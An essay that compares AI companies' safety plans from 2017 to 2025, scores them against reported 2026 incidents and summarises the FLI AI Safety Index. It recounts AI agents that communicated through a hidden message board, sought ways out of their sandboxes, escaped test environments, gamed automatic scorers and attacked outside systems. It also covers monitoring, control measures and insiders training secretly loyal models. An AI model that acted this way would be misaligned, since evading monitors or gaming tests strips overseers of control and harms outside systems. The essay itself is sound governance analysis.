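He favors starting early because he thinks a company that waits until it is forced to respond is unlikely to find a coherent answer. The question depends on unsettled facts and on open problems in ethics and the philosophy of mind. He also accepts that the issue probably matters less at present than most of his other goals.

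Concern for AI welfare can conflict with the safeguards on the same list. Developers stage situations to tempt a model into misbehaving, read what it writes and retrain it when it fails. If models have interests, some of this might wrong them. A scheming model would also have a motive to complain about monitoring, since a sympathetic developer might then watch it less closely. Bowman says concessions to models must not undermine the core safety goals or burden the company so heavily that it becomes irrelevant. Storing a retired model's weights instead of deleting them, for example, could meet both conditions. Karnofsky also raised AI welfare in July 2025, when he asked Wiblin whether the new "species" would be "having a good time".

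Bowman's other unusual goal is to strengthen society's defences in advance. He thinks that some defences, such as better security for critical infrastructure, are relatively tractable. This can be true even if Karnofsky was right to doubt, in February 2023, that society could adapt to risks as they happen. Karnofsky doubted this because he expected an explosive pace of change once AI was powerful enough.

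But preparation may have to be quick. If the best open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a hacking ability that a careful company keeps behind filters in January will be available to anyone by about May. Hospitals and power companies would have about four months to fix the vulnerabilities the new models can exploit. Outside the companies, the commenter who gave Hobbhahn a government-centred list also included emergency preparedness, to make governments more likely to detect urgent dangers and respond well.

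### Safety culture and published plans

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn wants everyone at a company building transformative AI, "from leadership to interns", to understand the consequences of a mistake. He thinks only armed forces might have such a culture today, and that AI companies are not on track to develop one.

He wants companies to stop building the most capable model they can and only then applying safety procedures, because such a model might do serious harm during development. At a minimum, he wants them to test partly trained versions throughout. The attack on Hugging Face supports his concern, since it came mainly from an unreleased model.

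His most drastic suggestion is that once AI can reliably do research, it might be reasonable for a company to dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the rest more computing power. At that point the company depends less on each employee and has more to lose from a reckless one. If it dismissed 200 of its 1,000 researchers, it could give each of the others 25% more computing power. He also wants plans that assume the culture is missing, which would probably mean heavy restrictions on most employees.

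Karnofsky had approached the same problem through company law and hiring. He warned that shareholders could sue a standard corporation for withholding a profitable but dangerous model. He favoured structures such as a public benefit corporation or a company controlled by a nonprofit, which allow leaders to put safety first but don't require it. He also wanted companies to choose staff and investors who would accept a decision to withhold a model.

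He also wanted companies to settle difficult questions in advance, such as when and how to approach the government. If OpenAI had settled that question, it might not have reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for tip-offs.

Hobbhahn wanted companies to write down answers of this kind for three audiences. A company should first tell its own decision-makers what the plan is, or admit that it hardly has one. If leaders accept much more risk than the average employee would, he thinks employees should know. Outside experts should see the full plan, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. The public should also get a detailed version because the technology affects almost everyone, though he expected companies to be too cautious about publicity to provide one.

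Publishing carries a risk he does not discuss. Models train on public text, so a detailed account of how a company catches misbehaviour could end up in the training data of the models it monitors. A company could keep the details of its monitors secret and still publish what most outsiders need, such as which evidence would make it stop and who decides.

### A small group seizing power

A leader who wants to misuse a company or a government today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. AI that can do their jobs would remove much of this protection. For example, a chief executive and two engineers who control the training of a company's next model could secretly train it to favour their interests, and the company might then give copies to its security team, lawyers and government customers. Solving alignment in Bowman's narrow sense would not prevent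 this, because a model that developers can steer reliably would also obey these three. Wei Dai's objection to the checklist rests on the same point.

None of the five documents sets out a defence against untrustworthy leaders. Hobbhahn lists trustworthy leaders among his assumptions. One of his security measures would help by preventing any employee from running a large, unmonitored retraining job, but the people who run the monitoring could still exempt themselves. Karnofsky's governance proposals protect a company's leaders from its shareholders, so they rely even more on the leaders. In 2025 he asked Wiblin whether AI might be "too loyal to us" and put psychopaths in charge, but this was only one of many questions he thought the world was neglecting.

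Texts written for governments go further. The 2025 paper on a centralised project includes plans for insiders who try to seize power, and the AI Futures Project would spread power over more companies and countries. For a single company, similar protection might include:

- approval from several people in different teams before anyone changes how a model is trained;
- permanent records of what executives ask internal models to do, open to an outside body;
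- audits that look for hidden loyalties in a finished model.

OpenAI already has monitors that read what its agents do, and similar monitors could flag suspicious instructions from people. The difficulty is that the company's leaders would have to give someone else the power to watch them.

Other demands on the lists could increase this risk. With strict compartments, fewer employees see enough to notice a plot. Dismissing the least trustworthy staff leaves fewer people who could refuse to take part, and the leaders would decide who is trustworthy. Spreading access widely would reduce any one group's power, but Karnofsky argued in 2023 that this is the wrong rule for systems that might become more powerful than nuclear weapons. A company can reduce the conflict by limiting who may copy a model while letting more people see how it is used.

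### Why the lists differ

If commercial interest explained the differences, company staff would rank a frontier position highly and avoid expensive demands. Bowman does rank it highly, and he wants a broad release partly to keep Anthropic "viable as a business", but he also makes expensive demands. Karnofsky suggested testing a decision that a company presents as good for humanity by asking whether the wish to succeed commercially could justify it too. That wish could justify staying near the frontier, protecting research secrets and making models reliable, but it would be a poor justification for preparing to withdraw products or accepting the judgment of outsiders.

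Independent authors have interests too. Hobbhahn wants significantly more resources for evaluations, which is the work his organisation, Apollo Research, does. Bowman sets a separate goal for interpretability and calls it one of Anthropic's distinguishing bets, while Hobbhahn puts it in his second layer and doubts that it will be strong enough to rely on alone. Both may be biased towards their own organisations' work, or they may have joined those organisations because they already believed in the methods, and the lists would look the same either way.

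Karnofsky seems a useful case for comparison because he wrote before joining Anthropic and gave an interview afterwards, though he already had a financial interest in 2023, when his wife was Anthropic's president. That year he wanted AI companies to put out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. In 2025 he defended Anthropic's wish to win the race, and said that a few years earlier he had not been sure a company could compete and put safety first at the same time. He thought Anthropic was doing both, though "this may not last".

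He became more demanding of governments. Two years after his lukewarm advice about alerting them, he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy playing an important role. That change would be hard to explain if the job had simply made him friendlier to the industry. The events of those two years could explain both changes.

Commercial pressure shows more clearly in companies' own commitments. Readiness to pause is central to Bowman's personal list, which is not binding, but Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy in February 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such promises.

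Inside knowledge explains some of the detail. Of the five documents, only Bowman's has a goal about research infrastructure for a company that is growing fast and leaving more of its work to models. Hobbhahn had to guess at basic facts. His first layer depends on whether models reason in readable text, but he could only assume that the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's latest models was readable. Outside authors like him have good reason to ask companies to publish more. But inside knowledge does not explain Bowman's two most unusual subjects, AI welfare and society's defences, because writing about them requires no confidential information.

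The writers' assumptions explain more of the differences in the table than either of the other accounts does. Hobbhahn allowed two or three years and a delay of at most three months, so he cut everything that was not urgent. He assumed that his imagined company would stay near the frontier, so he did not tell it to. Bowman expected a company to have time for a broad programme and to need customers throughout. Karnofsky doubted that society could adapt because he expected rapid change. The workshop sought a minimum that people from American and Chinese institutions had to agree on.

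Some differences have two equally plausible explanations. For example, Greenblatt wanted protection against the most capable states earlier than Bowman did. Bowman may have had a better idea of what such protection would require, or he may have been reluctant to give up online sales.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for the gap on insiders seizing power, because lists by both company staff and independent authors have it. The intended readers may matter more. The lists were mostly written to advise the people who run AI companies, who are unlikely to adopt a plan that treats them as the threat.

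### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they have done, whereas the lists recommend what companies should do. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, had seven experts assess nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the six areas and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the experts' assessments. The July edition was still the latest on the institute's home page in early December.

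The table shows overall grades and scores, where an A is 4.0, from the first edition and the two summer editions since. The last column gives the 2026 grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks and is the graded area closest to what the lists cover.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
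| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

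The leading companies have improved since 2024, but the letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, though its score is only 0.02 points below a C+. Comparisons over several years are rough because the institute has changed its indicators since the first edition, which had 42.

Much of the panel's advice matches the lists. The experts want Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. They want OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The panel also touches on insiders' power, a neglected subject. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the panel found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of the executives.

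The reviewers question the lists themselves on one point, objecting that "detection is not prevention", which applies to interpretability and to Hobbhahn's reliance on readable reasoning. The objection is fair if nobody acts on a warning, as happened at OpenAI in June and July. But a monitor can prevent harm if it can stop a run in time, so the response to a warning matters as much as the detector.

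One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Hobbhahn had asked for such plans eighteen months earlier. Companies have published fuller safety frameworks since then, but the panel found that these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

The panel also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. In his 2023 advice, Karnofsky had cited Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons as an example of self-regulation, and argued that a public commitment would make it hard for people inside a company to do something unsafe.

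Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it cannot filter requests or withdraw a model as Anthropic can. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, similarly objected that Stanford's ranking of companies by transparency favoured those that sell access to their models. It also complained that GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic facts although OpenAI had revealed nothing important about how it built the model.

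The complaint has some merit, but it does not fully explain Mistral's grade. The panel also asked the company to publish a safety framework and engage seriously with extreme risks, and a developer of open models can do both. Mistral also did not answer the survey, nor did Alibaba, xAI or DeepSeek.

Companies lose marks for not disclosing information, so the index partly measures openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety. Anthropic's best grade is a B+ for information sharing, and its worst is a D+ for existential safety. A company could raise its overall grade by publishing more documents without making its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

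The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the seven agreed. The summary says no company scored above a C- on existential safety, although the best grade in its own table is a D+. The reviewers are mostly academics, which limits conflicts of interest with the industry, but one leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute publishes the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations and does not claim to be neutral.

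The grades use evidence only up to early June, so they leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the autumn pauses and the arrival of METR's staff at Anthropic. These events could raise or lower a company's grade. OpenAI, for example, now has written procedures for safety cases, but it also has a record of employees' warnings that its executives did not act on.

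## How the lists can be tested, and how those of 2022–2023 held up

The Future of Life Institute's experts graded companies against their own idea of good practice. A poor grade means that a company ignored the advice, but the advice itself could still be wrong. To judge the advice, a reader has to break each list into claims that events could contradict. The authors made three kinds:

- **Forecasts** say what AI will be able to do, or how companies and governments will behave, by some date.
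- **Claims of feasibility** say that a developer could carry out a measure at a bearable cost.
- **Claims of benefit** say that a measure makes harm less likely.

### What counts as evidence

A forecast is easy to check if it gives a date and a quantity, and a bold forecast is more informative than a cautious one. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, a February 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. If it has not arrived by 2033, that will hardly count against his estimate, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. Hobbhahn's entries for 2025 and 2026 give task lengths, so that part of his forecast could clearly turn out wrong.

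One success shows that a measure is feasible, at least for the company that managed it. Anthropic's six-week delay showed that a developer can postpone a large training run without frightening its shareholders. It did not show that a developer could delay for a year, or that a poorer one could delay for six weeks. Failures are harder to interpret because a company may barely have tried. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of setting it up, so nobody learned whether the research would have worked.

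Showing that a measure helps requires comparing similar cases with and without it. OpenAI did this after the July attack and found that the software and instructions of its public products made attacks on outside systems far rarer. Few other measures have such direct evidence. More often, the evidence is an incident in which the measure was missing and someone's judgment that it would have helped.

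The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the lists' advice works. Suppose a company adopts a measure that supporters say cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, while critics say it does nothing. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 86% if the supporters are right and 73% if the critics are. Someone who began 50% confident in the supporters should end up only 54% confident. The actual evidence is weaker still, because most of the lists are about transformative AI, which nobody has built yet.

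Hindsight is also misleading. Anyone who knows about the message board that OpenAI's agents used will find warnings about it in old documents and overlook warnings about things that never happened. Scoring every item on a list, including the forgotten ones, gives some protection against this. A warning that people heed can also look mistaken, because the harm never happens.

Vague wording makes it too easy for an author or a company to claim success. The word "sometimes" covers one success in a hundred attempts, and almost any company can say it has taken "adequate measures" against spies, a phrase from a statement in a 2023 survey.

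### Hobbhahn's task lengths

*What's the short timeline plan?* came out in January 2025, so its entry for 2024 describes a year that had already ended. Its entries for 2025 and 2026 are forecasts.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected of AI | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Reliably does machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours; sometimes does research good enough for a conference workshop | METR measured four hours at an 80% success rate in early 2026; OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026; one AI-written workshop paper scored above the acceptance threshold in 2025 |
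| 2026 | Reliably does eight-hour engineering tasks; sometimes does research good enough for a top conference | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October; graders rejected both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues |

The measurements differ partly because they cover different tasks. METR uses tasks it can score, while OpenAI counted research work. Hobbhahn's forecast concerned engineering, which is usually easier to specify than research. He did not define "reliably", and he assumed "strong elicitation", meaning that people get the most out of a model with good prompts and software.

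On METR's tasks he was only a few months too optimistic. Its figures imply that the task length at an 80% success rate has doubled about every six months since early 2020. Extrapolating that pace puts the length at eight hours in the second half of 2026, roughly when he expected.

Hobbhahn's forecast was much less accurate on OpenAI's tasks. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach 80% in about August 2027, about 20 months after the end of the year for which he forecast reliable performance. Naam's estimates for real work inside companies are much lower, and the forecast would be even less accurate by that measure.

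The forecast about research papers is still unresolved. If AI could write an acceptable paper one time in five, two papers would both be rejected 64% of the time. Graders would have to reject 14 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in five. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering for their projects without help, which supports the engineering half of his forecast better than the research half.

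Hobbhahn's entry for 2027 is an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company. He thought it might come as early as the end of 2025 or in 2026. As of December 2026, there is almost no time left for that earlier forecast to come true.

His background assumptions have held up unevenly. He assumed that AI would keep its core design. GPT-6 Astra's looping calculations have put that assumption in doubt, although OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much has changed. His assumptions about governments have held up better. He expected no major treaty and no large new law in the United States or Britain, though he allowed that governments might make some voluntary commitments mandatory. California's framework for outside audits and New York's reporting rule are changes of about that size.

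### Yudkowsky's six conditions

Scoring the older lists item by item takes four labels:

- **Adopted:** at least one leading developer does it.
- **Dropped:** a developer did it or promised to, then withdrew.
- **Never tried:** no leading developer is publicly known to have done it.
- **Overtaken:** events removed something the item relied on.

Companies do some things in private, so a few items marked "never tried" may deserve a better score.

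The oldest list is *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, the institute whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development, wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who asked what a good project would need. It describes several levels of performance on each condition, such as "token", "improving" and "adequate". The table uses the "adequate" level.

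| Condition | What is adequate | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how dangerous the work is | Never tried | OpenAI's leaders can override their own safety advisers |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff learn only what they need to know | Adopted in part | OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 |
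| Strong operational security | No major government can steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort | Adopted in part | Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a weaker standard |
| Common good commitment | The long-run goal is roughly what people would want if they knew and understood more | Never tried | Bowman's checklist asks only that developers be able to steer their systems |
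| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who can devise new safety measures has "effectively unlimited political capital" | Tried in a weaker form, then dropped | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 |
| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else | Overtaken | The top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks |

Yudkowsky said he tended to divide things sharply into "not adequate" and "adequate", and by that standard no developer clearly passes on any of the six. In 2017 he thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a two-year lead. Google took first place on one index in October 2026 but held it for only a few weeks.

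This list is a plan in Karnofsky's sense, because it requires a project to meet every condition. Nobody can test whether every condition is necessary until a developer builds artificial general intelligence with one missing. Yudkowsky's reasoning is easier to examine. He expected a period of at least a year in which the developer could not yet safely use its system to stop others from building a dangerous one, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. His demands for secrecy and security depend on that period. The Meta model that leaked in 2023 caused no catastrophe, but it was far too weak to test his argument.

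Yudkowsky doubted that some of the strongest measures were worth attempting. He found it hard to see how a project could seek military-grade security without doing more harm than good, because he distrusted the institutions that could provide it. He also advised against trying to create a single global project that could take ten or more extra years to get alignment right, which he called "unrealistic". *AI 2040* asks for about the same amount of time, but through an agreement that leaves several companies in business.

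### Karnofsky's imagined company

In August 2022, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* assumed that Magma, Karnofsky's imagined company, would have six months to two years before a rival could deploy similar AI. No real developer appears to have had that much time in 2026, but many of the measures he proposed do not depend on it. The last two rows of the table come from his thinking that year about deploying such systems.

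| Item | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models accurately, for example by having AIs debate each other or by splitting up tasks | Adopted, but unfinished | Anthropic's agents worked on scalable oversight in 2026 and still exploited the scoring |
| Keep AIs in training off the internet in some cases | Adopted late | OpenAI resumed training without internet access on 1 October 2026 |
| Carry out "intense (and randomized)" audits | Adopted in part | Anthropic audited partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 |
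| Study a model's internal state, mainly as a test | Adopted | Anthropic's audits include this |
| Employ a team to keep estimating the odds of catastrophe | Adopted in part | METR's staff assess risk inside Anthropic |
| Have AIs check other AIs | Adopted | OpenAI's monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch |
| Rely on limited systems that do not plan far ahead | Overtaken | OpenAI built a model for long tasks, which kept looking for ways out of its sandbox |
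| Tempt a model with resources and do not punish it for taking them | Never tried | No public example |
| Make deals or merge with rivals to slow the race | Never tried | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026 |
| Create an international body that can censure or shut down dangerous projects | Never tried | The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal comes closest |

In the untried test, Magma would put a model in a virtual environment that the model could seize, and promise to spend $10 million running the environment whether or not the model took it over. Magma would then shut down both the model and the environment without penalising the model. Ordinary training penalises misbehaviour, so a model may learn to hide it. In this test, a model that wants resources gains by revealing that it wants them, which warns the developer. Karnofsky acknowledged that a model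 might still behave well in the hope that a later AI would repay it, but he thought this would be an unattractive gamble for the model.

The price is small by the standards of 2026, when OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day searching its agents' records, or $10 million every 20 days. But Karnofsky proposed the test only for a model that its developer believed was too weak to escape and take over. After July, a developer would need better grounds even for the weaker belief that the model could not break out of its test environment.

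He also advised that when an audit finds a problem, a company should conclude that its methods are not working, look for a fundamental improvement and warn others, rather than penalise the behaviour and carry on. OpenAI roughly followed this advice after the attack on Hugging Face, but not in June, when staff saw agents using a message board and let the tests continue.

### Karnofsky's two lists of 2023

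*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* claims that a small improvement in any of its four kinds of work would help a little. This is nearly impossible to refute, since almost any outcome is consistent with it. But Karnofsky also described what a large success would look like, specifically enough to check.

**Alignment research** counts as adopted. Nobody has found an inexpensive technique that keeps working on systems far beyond human ability, which would be the large success. He also hoped that a single convincing demonstration of a model deceiving its developers would strengthen the case for standards. The July attack prompted new rules at OpenAI, though the agents involved were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people.

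Companies adopted **standards and monitoring**, but Anthropic dropped the central promise. Karnofsky described a sequence in which a few companies adopt standards voluntarily, this creates work for evaluators and auditors, and governments then copy the arrangement and enforce it abroad. The first steps have happened. Companies published safety frameworks, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, and the White House accord leaves the companies to write much of the detail. No government has yet enforced such standards in another country.

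He was also right that a company could abandon the standard with no consequence beyond having to disclose the decision, as Anthropic did in February 2026. His example of a dangerous ability has been less useful than the structure around it. He imagined a rule that applied once a model could survive and replicate without help, but the published threshold that OpenAI feared Astra might cross in August 2026 was for hacking.

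The idea of **a careful company near the frontier** was also adopted, but the restraint that Karnofsky hoped would go with it gave way to competition. Anthropic has repeatedly released the highest-scoring model. The large success Karnofsky described was a lead of several months, spent on automated safety research. According to Amodei, Anthropic had such a lead early in 2026 and gave up much of it by holding back Mythos. But withholding a release is different from pausing to do safety research, and Amodei's account doesn't make clear how the company used the time.

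**Information security** was adopted in part. Karnofsky thought it might save the situation by itself in one far-fetched case, if an environment were secure enough to confine misaligned AIs more capable than people. *AI 2040* now depends on something close to this. In 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments, and they were much weaker than the systems *AI 2040* would confine.

Karnofsky's February 2023 list shares much of this ground but adds advice on how to run a company.

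| Item in the February 2023 list | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid hype; "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers" the better | Overtaken | The leading companies launched several models within weeks in autumn 2026 |
| Set up governance that can put the public ahead of profit | Adopted | A trust has a controlling role at Anthropic |
| Decide in advance whom to notify about danger | Adopted late | OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents after the Medicare breach |
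| Practise making hard decisions, such as whether to release a product | Adopted late | OpenAI's 2026 guidelines name the people who can veto a training run |
| Prepare staff and investors for costly decisions | Adopted in part | Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus |
| Make public or internal commitments, generally non-binding | Dropped | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause |
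| Stay commercially successful | Adopted | Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 |
| Do not treat open models as a key public benefit | Overtaken | The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months |
| Do not try to draw governments' attention to AI | Overtaken | Anthropic and OpenAI both called for public rules in 2026 |

The most useful result in this table is what happened to the commitments. Cold Takes recommended non-binding promises because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. Karnofsky thought a promise would still make good conduct more likely when bad conduct was more profitable. Anthropic's withdrawal shows how easily a company can escape such a promise. Yet the company delayed a training run nine months later, so dropping the promise did not end the behaviour. One such decision by one company is too little evidence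 to tell whether the old promise had any lasting influence.

He recognised a weakness in his advice about hype. Companies need publicity to recruit staff and raise money, he said, so they have to walk "a sort of tightrope" between success and caution. His list therefore told companies both to stay quiet and to stay relevant, and when these conflicted, the companies mostly chose to stay relevant.

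### What 51 experts agreed on

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) from the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed a wider group. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The respondents rated 50 statements about what developers of artificial general intelligence should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though only 30 of the statements required an answer.

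On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% agreement, including tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its faults. Only one statement lacked majority support, with 42.1% agreeing that developers should notify other developers before deploying a powerful model.

This near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Schuett and colleagues chose experts whose work they knew, and those who agreed with the project may have been more likely to reply. The named respondents include Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, so the survey partly recounts the views of people who wrote other lists. The statements were deliberately abstract. An expert could agree that a company should pause if it finds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" without specifying which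 capabilities qualify, and the survey did not cover when companies should begin any of the practices.

Company staff were the most supportive overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They were less supportive of some practices that would stop their work or involve the government. They averaged 1.36 on pausing, against 1.91 for both other groups, and 0.55 on notifying a government before deployment, against 1.45 for academics. These gaps are consistent with the idea that commercial interest shapes opinion, but there were only 25 company respondents and fewer in each of the other groups, and no difference between groups on any single statement was statistically significant.

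The survey also recorded what companies were publicly doing in May 2023. The team found no sign of board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, emergency plans or risk assessments before training. The table shows what happened to seven practices afterwards.

| Practice | Agreement in 2023 | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models before release | 98% | Adopted in part; METR works inside Anthropic, and outside evaluators have narrower access at OpenAI |
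| A practised emergency plan | 96% | Adopted late; OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts followed the July attack |
| Reporting accidents to governments and other developers | 96% | Adopted loosely; OpenAI told Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach |
| Risk assessment before training | 94% | Adopted in part; OpenAI introduced safety cases in autumn 2026 |
| Pausing if a model is dangerous enough | 92% | Dropped from Anthropic's policy as a firm promise, though both companies paused in 2026 |
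| A risk committee on the board | 81% | Pending; signatories of the White House accord "will aim" for something similar by 31 January 2027 |
| Treating internal use like a public release | 78% | Adopted late; OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use |

Expert agreement predicted adoption poorly. Almost all the experts supported outside audits in May 2023, but METR's staff did not start working inside Anthropic until October 2026. Outside audits require companies to give auditors access, and the companies did so only after a summer of incidents.

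The last row shows the most serious misjudgment. The statement on treating internal use like a release ranked 45th out of 50 by average rating, and only 28% of those who answered strongly agreed with it. Yet the July attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, and an internal agent broke into the Medicare website. The statement on monitoring had 98% support but covered only "deployed systems".

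### What the authors foresaw and missed

Karnofsky came closest to describing the events of 2026. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* he warned that free access to the internet could be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes and copy itself. His list of vulnerabilities that a company should look for included "unexpected channels" through which AI systems might communicate. He also gave the example of a model that corrupts its development environment so that its code seems to perform better than it does. Wijk and colleagues found similar false entries in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

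The example of the corrupted environment is better evidence of foresight than a lucky phrase would be, because he explained how reward hacking could produce such behaviour. In the survey, one respondent proposed that groups of AI systems should communicate in English, with logs for investigators to study after an incident, which is almost exactly what helped the investigators in July. This match is weaker evidence, because Schuett and colleagues collected 50 such suggestions on top of their own 50 statements, and with 100 ideas, a close match to some later event is no surprise.

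None of these lists described outsiders being harmed by a developer's own test of a dangerous ability. Yudkowsky feared theft, and Karnofsky's 2023 standard restricted deployment and training at larger scale. A company could have followed a rule against releasing dangerous models and still run ExploitGym. The agents' main motive was to find out how a test was scored, which was also more ordinary than the lists led readers to expect.

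The early authors also expected the careful developer to have a longer lead. Yudkowsky wanted a year or more, Magma had at least six months, and the playbook's large success needed several months. With leads of a few weeks, the most practical measures are those a company can carry out without pausing development, such as monitoring, audits and having AIs check one another.

These lists hardly mention reading a model's written reasoning, which later became one of the main safeguards. Karnofsky's nearest idea was "legibility". If asked for a better solar panel, a legible system would teach people the principles so that they could work out the rest themselves, rather than just give them instructions that happened to work. Legibility concerns the final answer, and the early lists do not include protecting the reasoning that leads up to it. Hobbhahn was asking developers to protect that reasoning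 by January 2025.

The people who wrote these lists have published little that reviews them. MIRI's editors added reminders throughout *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* that the text dates from 2017, and noted that Elon Musk had since left OpenAI's board, but did not rescore the conditions. Shlegeris's criticism of his own 2023 talk and Karnofsky's July 2025 interview with Wiblin come closest to retrospectives. In the interview, Karnofsky repeated his belief that most AI developers would not slow down if the cautious ones did. That belief remains untested because no company stopped for long enough in 2026.
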